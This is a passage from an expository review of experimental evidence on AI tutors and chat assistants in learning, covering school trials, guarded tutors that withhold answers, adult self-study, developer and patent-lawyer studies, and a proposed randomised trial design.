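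Their case draws on both sides of the older dispute. The learner attempts each step and so practises recalling the method, as the Bjorks recommend. A learner who gets stuck receives help with only that step, which spares a beginner the long search that Sweller warns against. Unlike a textbook, the tutor can also respond to mistakes as they happen, such as when an adult subtracts the denominators.

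Tutoring software held answers back before ChatGPT, and rigorous studies found that good versions helped students learn significantly more, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation. Many students didn't want to use it, but a tutor that can hold a conversation might appeal to more of them. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, from the policy institute Brookings, draws on four recent randomised trials to argue that AI can now do much of the work of human tutors and scripted hints.

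### What goes into a guarded tutor

Most guarded tutors are a general AI model with added instructions. The designer writes these in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the learner's first message and that the learner normally doesn't see. A system prompt for (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 might contain the problem, a line-by-line solution, a warning that learners often subtract the tops and bottoms separately and get 6/6, and rules for replying.

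The tutor can check each line of the learner's work against the stored solution. The solution also kept early tutors from teaching mistakes, which current models are less likely to do. It can still keep the tutor to the method the class uses, and the list of typical mistakes shows which errors to look for.

Hints usually go from vague to specific. The tutor might ask which part of the problem comes first, then whether halves can be subtracted directly from eighths, then what 1/2 is in eighths. The designer must also decide what happens if the learner is still stuck. Bastani and colleagues told their tutor never to give the full solution, but that can leave a learner who lacks a step with no way forward. Older programs avoided this by ending with a "bottom-out" hint that gave the answer. If a tutor gives the answer after just one attempt, though, a learner can type any number to get it.

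Besides prompting the model, some designers train it further on examples of good teaching or have it search the course's slides and readings before it replies. Pupils can still paste the problem into a different chatbot, and they can switch off the study modes that AI companies offer in their general assistants.

### A physics lesson at home

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) tested a tutor called PS2 Pal in a Harvard physics course. Students had one lesson on surface tension and, a week later, one on fluid flow. For the first lesson, one group worked at home with the tutor while the other went to class, where students tried problems together before the instructor explained them. The groups swapped for the second lesson. Everyone took a test before and after each lesson.

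Students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time. Their median gain over the pre-test was more than double the gain in class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026) describes this claimed effect as surprisingly large. A ratio can make a gain look bigger than it is, since a gain of two marks on a short test is double a gain of one. Even so, the comparison was demanding, because active lessons of this type beat lectures by 0.46 SD in the earlier Harvard experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues.

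The PS2 Pal trial can't show that holding back answers helped, because both groups had to try problems before anyone explained them. MindShift, an education news site, reports that students did the same activities in both settings, and that Kestin gave PS2 Pal the feedback notes he planned to use in class. The tutor's instructions were to reveal the answer after encouraging students to think and try the problem. The gain more likely came from students at home being able to work at their own speed and get replies to their own mistakes, while an instructor has to speak to a whole room.

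Unlike in ordinary home study, staff scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom. The Hechinger Report doubts that even highly motivated Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own. Students also took the tests soon after each lesson, when the material was still fresh.

A smaller trial by researchers from Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools, involved 165 pupils in UK secondary schools. Some pupils got help from LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, while a human tutor reviewed its messages. Others chatted with a human tutor or read hints written in advance. On later topics, the success rate was 66% after help from LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after the fixed hints, according to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. Both kinds of chat could respond to a pupil's particular mistakes,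 but the fixed hints couldn't. The trial didn't test LearnLM without a human reviewer, so it doesn't show how well an unreviewed AI tutor would work in a school.

### A tutor against a worked solution

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to comparing a guarded tutor with ready answers. In March 2026, more than 6,000 pupils in middle schools around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent a mathematics period on NUMI, a practice platform with short videos, instant marking and worked solutions. Some pupils, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor beside each exercise, which was told to avoid direct answers and guide them through the problem in stages. The others could look at a worked solution after a mistake. This is a harder test than comparing the tutor with no help, because the comparison group already had good software.

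Oreopoulos and colleagues suspected that pupils would use a tutor properly only if they had a reason to, so they also randomly assigned some pupils to a mastery rule that required them to watch at least a minute of the video and get three questions in a row right before moving on. A pupil who got one answer from the tutor without understanding it would still have to solve the next question alone.

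In the first exercise, pupils under the rule attempted 4.6 more questions and were 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right. But they got only 1.2 more right, so about three-quarters of the extra attempts were wrong. On a test a week later, the rule on its own made no clear difference. Making people try again apparently isn't enough if they don't find out what they are doing wrong.

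Pupils with the AI tutor did about one fewer question in that exercise and worked more slowly, but they got more of their attempts right. The difference was clearest after a mistake, when their next attempt was more likely to be correct. They also needed fewer attempts to reach a right answer, although it took them longer.

A week later, pupils who had both the tutor and the mastery rule scored about three percentage points higher than pupils who had only the rule on the question matching the first exercise. The two groups scored about the same on a topic they hadn't practised. Three points on a single question is roughly 0.06 to 0.08 SD, unless nearly everyone got it right or nearly everyone got it wrong. That would be a respectable gain for one class period, compared with software that already explained mistakes. But the estimate is only marginally significant, and it is the best result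 from several exercises and several combinations of tutor and rule, so chance could account for it. FutureEd adds that the gain was mainly on the easiest fraction questions, which were most like the ones pupils had practised.

A longer trial suggests why the gains from such tutors might stay small. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) spent two school years following pupils who had Khanmigo, the AI tutor attached to Khan Academy's free exercises. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what Khan Academy practice achieves without AI. Nearly all the pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. A tutor can't correct a misunderstanding if the pupil doesn't reply, and the pupils who most need help may be the ones who want to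 finish and leave.

### A course assistant and lower grades

One university trial seems to show serious harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who ran the fractions experiments.) The researchers paired 30 instructors who taught the same or similar subjects and randomly chose which would add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected.

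Where instructors taught the same course, students with access to the assistant got grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all the courses, the loss was 0.29 SD and less certain (p < .10). Recorded participation in the course's online system, including discussion posts, quizzes and assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university as for others.

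These effects are very large for a tool that few students used, which is the main criticism education researcher Brendan Bartanen makes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. With so little use, Bartanen would have expected an effect near zero, and he thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

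Simple division strongly supports his point. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and 15% of students did so in the courses with a 0.37 SD loss, the average user must have lost about 2.5 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The blogger L O L G O P, who is hostile to AI in schools, reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026) that grades also fell among students who never used the assistant. L O L G O P thinks an official assistant made AI use look expected or permitted, so students changed how they worked generally. They could have turned to ChatGPT, for example. That is possible, but the trial's records cover only the university's own tool.

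Differences between instructors could also explain the results. The researchers assigned the 30 instructors to groups, rather than the 2,379 students individually, so a few strict markers in one group could lower its average grade considerably. Grades also depend on what work each instructor sets and how they mark it, so they measure learning much less precisely than a shared unassisted test. Participation depends on the instructor too, because one who sets fewer quizzes will get fewer submissions even if students work just as hard.

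Whatever caused the lower grades, the trial provides little evidence about guarded tutors. Instructors could switch the assistant from giving direct answers to guiding students towards them, but only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work, which is what a guarded tutor is meant to provide.

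In the same month, Jing Liu released a more encouraging study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that 6,000 Arizona pupils could use by typing, drawing or talking. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a state test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The difference may arise because pupils who practise every week are keener on mathematics. Half of the 6,000 reached two problems a week, which is unusual for educational software.

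### Changing the next problem

Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish trial, has since helped to test a tutor that adapts the practice problems rather than the explanations. Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the Wharton School, built it with Bastani and three other researchers. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes the design. Close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students took an optional online Python course over five months. All used the same chatbot, which didn't give away answers. Half got a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm picked each problem based on the student's answers so far, how often they had revised their code, and how they talked to the chatbot.

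The students with adjusted problems did better on the final exam. Chung and colleagues expressed the gap as six to nine months of extra schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate". Beginners gained the most. Students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed series, perhaps because it ran from easy to hard and they could get through the easy part quickly.

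Nobody in this trial could get answers from the tutor, so withholding them can't explain the difference between the groups, but study time might. Students with adjusted problems spent about an hour on each module, while the others spent half an hour or less. The algorithm may have kept problems hard enough to be interesting but not hopeless, so that students chose to continue, which is roughly what the Bjorks mean by a desirable difficulty. A further trial in which both groups practise for the same time would be needed to show whether adjusted problems also teach more per hour. These students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their university applications, and pupils who dislike the subject might not stay for the extra half hour.

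### Steering people who have the same tool

Comparing people with AI to people without it mixes up many differences. Researchers can isolate the effect of how people use a tool by giving everyone the same one and guiding only some of them. Contractor and Reyes, the economists who ran the Vermont essay experiment, found six randomised experiments of this kind. The table shows how much the guidance raised scores on a later test.

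| Experiment | How researchers steered learners | Gain (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | A tutoring prompt that withholds answers | 0.18 |
| Bassner and colleagues | A tutor that gives help in stages | None detectable |
| Hou and colleagues | A set sequence of prompts for students to use | 0.78 |
| Gallegos | Written advice on using AI | 0.22 |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 |
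| Franco and colleagues | Written advice on using AI | None |

Only the first two experiments built the steering into the tutor, and their results conflict. The 0.18 SD in the Turkish trial is the guarded tutor's lead over the open chatbot, which had done harm, but the guarded tutor had no lead over books. Three of the other four experiments raised scores with an AI that was free to give answers.

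The largest gain comes from an experiment in which the AI did not withhold answers. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), construction engineering students studied the same slides and then reviewed them by rereading, by asking an AI platform whatever they liked, or by using the same platform with a five-step sequence of prompts. The students with the sequence scored two to three points higher, out of 18, on questions that required explanation, but no better on multiple-choice questions. Students who used the AI as they liked did about as well as those who reread the slides.

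Hou and colleagues based their sequence on the theory that people learn by selecting, organising and connecting ideas for themselves. Yet the first three prompts give much of that work to the AI. They ask for a concept's core meaning in two or three sentences, its most important points in order, and a real-world example that includes its key features. The students may have benefited because the prompts ask for useful things, and because short explanations with examples prepare students well for questions that require explanations. Novices often don't know what to ask, and a list of questions helps with that without hiding any answers.

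Written advice helped in one experiment but not in the other, by Franco and colleagues, even though it reduced pasting there. Those students may have pasted because they didn't want to do the work, and they could have found other ways to avoid it.

### What the averages contain

Contractor and Reyes pooled 24 estimates from 14 randomised experiments in which people could use an AI tool while learning and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. Kraft classes 0.20 SD as a large effect for an education programme, but many of these experiments were short and tested people on exactly what they had just studied.

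Other averages are much higher. Fan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, pooled 36 studies of university students and got 0.50. They list six earlier averages, which run from 0.39 to 0.86. They accepted any experiment, randomised or not, that had a comparison group without AI and reported enough statistics. They didn't require an unassisted test, and they counted motivation and attitudes as learning outcomes. The average was 0.36 for what they call attainments, which are mostly scores on tests and set tasks. Counting only attainments removes a little under half of the difference between 0.50 and 0.19. Some of the rest may come from experiments that weren't randomised, or from tests that students took with AI available.

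Even a careful average is a poor guide to any one tutor's effect, because the comparison groups differ so much. Suppose students score 10 marks on an unassisted test after using a certain AI tutor, and the SD is 4. If similar students score 8 after practising from a textbook, the tutor's effect is 0.5 SD. If they score 10 after a good active lesson, its effect is zero, even though the tutor's students learned just as much. Contractor and Reyes warn about this and give examples from real trials. Kestin's comparison group had active teaching, the LearnLM trial compared its tutor with human tutors and fixed hints, and Chung's comparison group had the same AI tutor with a different order of problems.

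It also combines open chatbots with guarded tutors, and people who were free to stop early with people who had a fixed amount of time. If one kind of AI help does harm and another does good, the average could be close to zero or mildly positive without describing either. The range of 0.08 to 0.29 reflects how precisely Contractor and Reyes estimated the average effect. The effect of the next tutor a school buys could easily fall outside that range.

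There are also few trials to sort into better groups. *Education Week* reported in November 2026, in "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple", that Stanford researchers had reviewed 1,686 papers and found only 52 studies, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. Students in those studies generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. An earlier Stanford review of AI in schools had found 20 such studies among 800, so their number has grown but their share has barely changed.

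### Does withholding do the work?

Guarded tutors hold back the answer, but they also require an attempt, respond to errors and often keep people working longer. The trials only partly separate these factors, but they give some reason to think that withholding answers matters less than the attention it gets suggests.

The best evidence for withholding answers comes from the Turkish trial, but its guarded tutor also had the correct solutions, which the open chatbot lacked. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool that sends suggestions to human tutors while they teach. Pupils whose tutors had it were more likely to master their topics, and the gains were especially large for pupils of tutors with low initial ratings. These tutors gave away fewer answers but also asked more guiding questions, and as in the Turkish trial, either difference could have helped.

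In other experiments, learners did fine when they could see full solutions. In Pardos and Bhandari's experiment, people who could open ChatGPT's worked solutions gained at least as much as people with human-written hints. Physics students in Göttingen who used a questioning chatbot did no better than those who had a complete solution on paper. Kestin's students also got the answer eventually. All of these learners had something to do besides copy, and most had little to gain from copying.

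Requiring pupils to attempt problems doesn't seem to be enough to improve learning. The mastery rule in the Tennessee trial led to several more attempts per pupil but, by itself, no clear learning gain. The evidence on extra time is mixed. Chung's students practised for twice as long and learned more, while students with the guarded tutor in Turkey spent longer than open-chatbot users but only matched students with books. Kestin's students learned more in less time.

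Responding to errors has the most support. It is the main thing the AI tutor in Tennessee added to software that already had worked solutions, and the LearnLM trial supports it too. It would also explain why PS2 Pal did well with the feedback notes from a good class. But the gains are small in fair comparisons, and a tutor can respond only to errors that learners reveal.

Withholding the answer may still be necessary to get learners to attempt the problem. An adult who reads 5/16 before trying it never writes the 6/6 that would show where they went wrong. After that attempt, a full solution that points out the mistake may teach them as much as a series of hints, provided they do the next problem alone. To test this, researchers would have to give two groups the same tutor, require an attempt from both, and let only one group see the full solution afterwards. Oreopoulos and colleagues came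 close to this design, but their pupils could open a worked solution without having the tutor respond to their mistake, so the two kinds of help differed in more than how much of the answer they revealed.

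## Adults who study alone with a chat assistant

For nearly all the learners in these trials, a teacher or researcher chose the topic, decided how long to spend on it and set a test at the end. An adult relearning fractions with only a chat assistant has nobody to check whether (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 is a sensible place to start, or to make them do the next problem without help.

Psychologists call organising your own study self-regulated learning. It means setting a goal, choosing material and methods, noticing what isn't working and changing it. The largest records of adults attempting this come from massive open online courses (MOOCs), which universities began to offer free in the early 2010s. Anyone can join or leave these courses.

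### What changes without a school

In a good lesson, the teacher decides when pupils have seen enough examples and should work alone. Adults studying alone have to turn down help themselves, usually when they are stuck and want it most. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* compares two students who train with the same AI tutor. Both get tips at key moments, but one can also ask for help at any time. The article concludes that help on demand can reduce practice and long-term skill, even when learners know that it harms them. Ready answers are therefore more harmful without a teacher than a classroom trial would suggest, and warning learners may not prevent the harm.

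In a 2017 study of 4,831 learners in six MOOCs, Kizilcec, Pérez-Sanagustín and Maldonado found that those who reported setting goals and planning their work were more likely to achieve what they wanted from the course, while those who reported seeking help were less likely to. This doesn't show that asking for help is a mistake, since people who are struggling have more reason to ask. But it is hard to turn people into planners. Kizilcec and other colleagues later tried short planning exercises and similar prompts with about 250,000 students in 247 online courses. The planning exercises increased activity in the first few weeks but not the share of students who finished.

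Without an unassisted test, an adult's illusion of progress can last for months. A learner of Spanish may discover the gap when trying to order dinner in Madrid, but someone who reads about the French Revolution with an assistant may never learn how little they remember. However, adults studying alone lack one incentive to copy that students in the Turkish school trial had, because copying an answer there raised a student's grade.

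Adults also choose their own goals, which should make them more willing to read the steps of a solution. In nine Harvard MOOCs that Justin Reich studied in 2014, most people who said they meant to finish didn't, but 22% of them earned a certificate, compared with 6% of those who said they only wanted to browse.

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed the online courses that Harvard and MIT ran on edX. About half of the people who registered never opened the course, and only 3% of all registrants completed one in 2017–18. The completion rate was much higher, at 46%, among those who had signed up for a paid verified certificate.

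This freedom to stop is the best argument for ready answers in private study. School trials compare an hour with an assistant to an hour with a textbook, but an adult who gets stuck on a textbook problem at home can stop studying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that practising alone teaches twice as much per minute as reading an assistant's solutions, but the adult gives up after ten minutes alone and would have read solutions for half an hour. Reading solutions then teaches more in total. However, the course records don't show that people leave because they get stuck. An assistant can also shorten study, because someone who sat down to do ten problems will finish them sooner.

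Prior knowledge varies more among adults than within a school class. One adult asking about fractions may never have understood them, while another may have last used them thirty years ago. Expertise reversal predicts that a full solution will help the first but deprive the second of a chance to recall the method. Many adults return to subjects they once studied or learn things close to their work, so the second kind of learner is probably more common among them than among schoolchildren. This is a reason to expect ready answers to do somewhat more harm to adults on average, though the effect on any one adult depends on what that person already knows.

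Finally, many adults who ask for an answer don't want to learn anything. Someone adjusting a recipe needs to know that the amount is 5/16 of a litre, and the assistant serves them well by telling them. The difficult case is someone who needs the answer now and the skill later, which is common at work.

### Explanations against bare answers

The experiments on adults reproduce only some of these conditions. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to our adult with the fractions. In its first experiment, 1,200 people practised high-school mathematics problems. Some saw only the correct answer, and others also got an explanation from GPT-4. Within each group, some had to try the problem before seeing any help, and others saw the help first. Everyone then answered similar new questions without help.

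People who had seen explanations did better on the test than people who had seen only answers, and the gain was largest for those who had tried the problem first. Explanations helped even when they came before the attempt. Participants' written accounts of their methods showed that they were using the strategies from the explanations, as the theory of worked examples predicts.

The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that, among people who got no explanation, those who saw the answer first got about 85–90% of the practice problems right, compared with about 30–35% for those who tried first. Seeing the answer first did not raise their test scores, which were about 50–52%, compared with about 52–55% for those who tried first.

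Some participants got explanations from a version of GPT-4 instructed to imitate a human tutor. In a talk about the work, Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, describes a problem where the ordinary version gave a correct but obscure formula, while the tutor version suggested choosing a value for an unspecified number. For example, if a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, a student could suppose it started at $100. The tutor version may have helped slightly more, but the evidence is weak.

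In a second experiment, people who read explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than people who read correct explanations but more than people who saw only the correct answer. This fits the Turkish trial, in which wrong methods didn't seem to carry over to the exam. These results should reassure someone with no teacher to catch an assistant's mistakes, though a wrong method may do more harm than an arithmetic error.

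Kumar and colleagues also found that explanations made people feel, correctly, that they had learned more, and made the test seem easier. But the researchers chose the problems and, in the better condition, made people try them first. Adults studying alone at home have to make themselves try first.

### Learning a tool while doing a job

Software developers often have to learn something to finish a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recreated this situation with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer and a function for retrieving records. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

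The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for programmers. The gap was 0.74 SD. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group without AI scored higher even though the quiz covered both tasks and four of the 26 people in that group never finished the second one.

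The task instructions explained the necessary concepts and gave examples of how to use them, even to the developers without AI, so the result doesn't show that unaided struggle works better than worked examples. The study compared developers who studied examples and then wrote code with developers who studied the same examples and had an assistant available to write it. Sweller would expect the first approach to work well.

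More than half of these developers had at least seven years of coding experience, and 38 of the 52 had used asyncio, an older Python library for the same purpose, so expertise reversal also predicts that they would learn less with AI help. The two groups' scores differed most on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had made more errors during the task and had fixed them on its own.

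Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six patterns. The table shows the average time and quiz score for each:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
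| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. The whole loss seems to come from the people who let the assistant do the thinking, including those who spent the longest doing so. Two of the successful patterns involved getting complete code from the assistant, so receiving the answer doesn't explain the difference.

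As in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments, though, people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers. Two people are also far too few to show that generating code and then asking about it is the best method.

The developers knew in advance that they would be quizzed, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. Engineers at work usually have no quiz, so more of them might delegate everything. However, the study also encouraged delegation by telling people to finish as fast as they could. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, which write and run code with little prompting, because writing a question at least makes people think about the task. According to its title, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a paper on such agents, found that they improve productivity but harm understanding.

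The developers with AI correctly reported having learned less than the group without AI, so they didn't overrate their progress, at least relative to the others. Perhaps they noticed because they could see that they hadn't written the code on the screen.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found no loss in a larger experiment with a different sort of task. They recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Participants could earn supermarket vouchers worth up to about $18 for good work.

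Using AI improved the reply by 1.24 SD among people who had completed less than half of a course after high school, and by 0.83 SD among people with more education. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without the assistant. Among the less educated, people who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher than those who hadn't. Among the more educated, the gain was 0.07 SD, which could be chance, as could the difference between the two gains.

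So a small part of a very large improvement remained. Cruces and colleagues call this "carry over" and not learning, because the questions were about the same case and came straight after it. The gain came from a question asking for the root cause of the problem, which the assistant may already have told participants. Nobody had to diagnose a new company, so the result shows that people remembered some of what they had read, but not that they had become better at diagnosing business problems.

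Among people who got the assistant's help with most of the task, fast and slow workers wrote equally good replies, but the slower workers scored about 0.67 SD higher on the unaided questions. This advantage remained after Cruces and colleagues controlled for education, age and work experience, but they didn't measure interest in the task, so they couldn't control for it. Adults studying alone have no record of their own to compare with these results, but they could probably judge their learning better by the time they spend between getting a solution and moving on than by the quality of their finished work.

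### Summaries against searching

In much private study, people want to find out about a subject rather than practise, and they now often ask a chatbot where they would once have opened several websites. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web search. Many then had to write advice on the topic, for instance to a friend.

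People who had read summaries ended up with shallower knowledge than those who had searched, even when the summary and the search results contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun think this is because searchers have to find and combine sources themselves. Their reasoning resembles the Bjorks' argument for generating answers, but it concerns assembling an explanation rather than recalling one.

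Their participants reported learning less from the AI summary, although a summary is easier to read. In the Harvard physics lectures, by contrast, students felt they learned more from the smoother lesson. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment also noticed that they had learned less. So some adults can tell when an assistant has done the work for them, particularly when the work they skipped is obvious. It may be harder to notice after following a neat solution to a fraction problem.

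The result may not favor search engines in general. PsyPost points out that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to question a summary or ask follow-up questions. Depth of knowledge is also different from a score on a later test, and in the Vermont essay experiment, students who could use both ChatGPT and the web learned slightly more facts than students who could use only the web.

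*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday browsing, found that people who took up chatbots visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined chat with search. Experiments that restrict people to one or the other may therefore exaggerate the loss in learning. A curious adult can ask the assistant for an overview, then read the sources it mentions and write their own account. Melumad and Yun's findings apply best to someone who stops at the overview.

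### Why the senior lawyers gained

The longest of these experiments on adults seems to contradict expertise reversal. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A patent application describes an invention and defines, in carefully worded claims, what the owner can stop others from copying. New lawyers take years to learn to write one.

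The researchers gave 90 of the lawyers InFlow, a Google writing tool, and had the other 43 work as usual. According to Jeong-hwan Park's forum post explaining the trial to Korean programmers, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), InFlow could rewrite a passage on request, insert new text, find inconsistencies and comment on a draft as an editor, an expert or a reader.

After about ten days and again after about ninety, the lawyers drafted part of an application from an inventor's notes. Those with InFlow wrote drafts that were better by 0.34 SD the first time and 0.38 SD the second, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved most. All the lawyers then had to correct an error-filled patent draft without AI. The errors included the word "essential" in a place where it would needlessly narrow the patent. Two patent lawyers from another firm scored each submission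 without knowing who had used InFlow.

Senior lawyers who had worked with InFlow for three months scored 0.45 SD higher on this test than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out. The researchers think people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI's help into lasting skill, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on AI and work. David Autor, the MIT economist who led the study, told Lichtenberg that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence" (*The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, 2026).

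The trial had too few juniors to show reliably whether its results conflict with expertise reversal, which would lead us to expect juniors to gain more than seniors. Only 24 juniors took the unassisted test, 17 who had worked with InFlow and 7 who had not. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only an effect of about 1.3 SD or more, so they could easily have missed a gain of 0.45 SD, the same as the seniors', or a loss of that size. The seniors' gain is better supported because it rests on 67 people, but the difference between seniors and juniors is close to a guess.

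If the difference is real, the most convincing explanation is that InFlow changed different parts of the two groups' work. Senior lawyers spend much of their time judging drafts, and InFlow produces text on request, which gives them more to judge. Three months with it was therefore probably extra practice at the skill the test measured. Juniors learn by writing claims and having a senior correct them, and InFlow could write some of those claims, which would reduce their practice. This explanation fits the Bjorks' account of practice and doesn't conflict with expertise reversal, which concerns how much explanation to give someone who is learning a method.

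The test may also have favoured people who had used AI, because the researchers generated the faulty draft with AI. Lawyers who had spent three months correcting an AI's prose may have known what kinds of mistake to expect, which is a useful skill but narrower than legal judgment. If this were the whole explanation, the gain should shrink when a person writes the faulty draft.

InFlow may also have told the seniors things they didn't know, in which case its help wasn't redundant. An expert can judge a suggestion they hadn't considered and keep it if it is good, but a junior may accept a bad one. The lawyers received comments on their own drafts as well as ready-made text, and in the school trials, responding to a learner's work was the best-supported feature of a tutor.

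The trial included no novices in Sweller's sense, since even a "junior" patent lawyer with five years' experience isn't one. In other work, less experienced people have kept some of what they gained. The Slow Panic, a newsletter, describes research on 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies as they typed. Productivity rose by about 15%, with much larger gains among the newer and weaker agents. When the system failed, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. The suggestions may have served as worked examples of good replies, which agents saw many times a day and had to adapt.

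Experienced professionals can lose skill too, as Scientific American (2026) reports of specialist physicians who worked with AI. Whether experts gain or lose from using AI may depend less on their expertise than on whether it leaves them the work that maintains their skills. For example, doctors get less practice at finding what matters on a screen when software marks it for them.

A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota had a result between these. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start of a legal assignment and the other only for the final edit. In a podcast summarised by the American Arbitration Association, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says the students who used AI early did better later, even without it. They may have understood the law better, or just had a better start on the same assignment.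 Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) warns that the study does not show how years of relying on AI affect a lawyer's development.

Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that Google paid for the patent trial and made the tool, and that the firms did patent work for Google. Because the marking was blind, it is hard to see how these ties could have changed the scores. A bigger limitation in applying the trial to people who study alone is that the lawyers were professionals with clients and colleagues who would have noticed bad work.

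### The missing trial

None of these experiments followed adults who chose their own subject and studied it for months as they pleased, then tested them without help some time after they stopped. The mathematics, programming and business experiments gave people a task and tested them in the same session. The lawyers' trial lasted three months, but their employers chose the subject, and the test came while they were still using the tool.

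A trial could recruit people who have just signed up to learn something and let them choose from perhaps five subjects that already have good tests, such as algebra, Python or Spanish. Everyone would take a short test. Researchers would then randomly assign people to groups within each subject and level of knowledge, so that each group had a similar mix of beginners and people relearning a subject.

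One group would get an open chatbot. A second would get the same chatbot, set to ask for an attempt before showing a full solution and then comment on the attempt. Both groups could eventually see every answer, so a difference between them would come from the attempt and the comments on it. A third group would study with whatever they normally use. Researchers couldn't realistically keep that group from using AI. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Comparing the third group with the others would therefore show the effect of being offered an assistant, not the effect of AI itself.

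The researchers would also have to account for the effect of the test itself, since people who expect an exam may study differently. They would tell half of each group about the test at the start and tell the other half only that there would be a paid session later. If the open chatbot did harm only among people who didn't expect a test, that would be good evidence that the lack of an exam matters.

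People would study as much or as little as they liked for three months, and the software would record how long they spent. Three months later, they would predict their score on a supervised test and then take it without help. The test would include problems unlike those they had practised. People who had stopped studying would be paid the same to take the test as those who had continued, so that the results included dropouts.

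To detect an effect of 0.15 SD by the usual standards, the trial would need about 700 people in each group at the final test. About a third of the lawyers dropped out of their trial, so this one would have to recruit roughly 1,050 per group, and probably more, since its participants would have no employer supporting them. If half the participants were beginners, a trial of this size could also detect a difference of 0.30 SD or more between the effect on beginners and the effect on everyone else. The expertise reversal studies, which covered many kinds of support, found a difference about three times that size.

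## What a general assistant should do when asked for an answer

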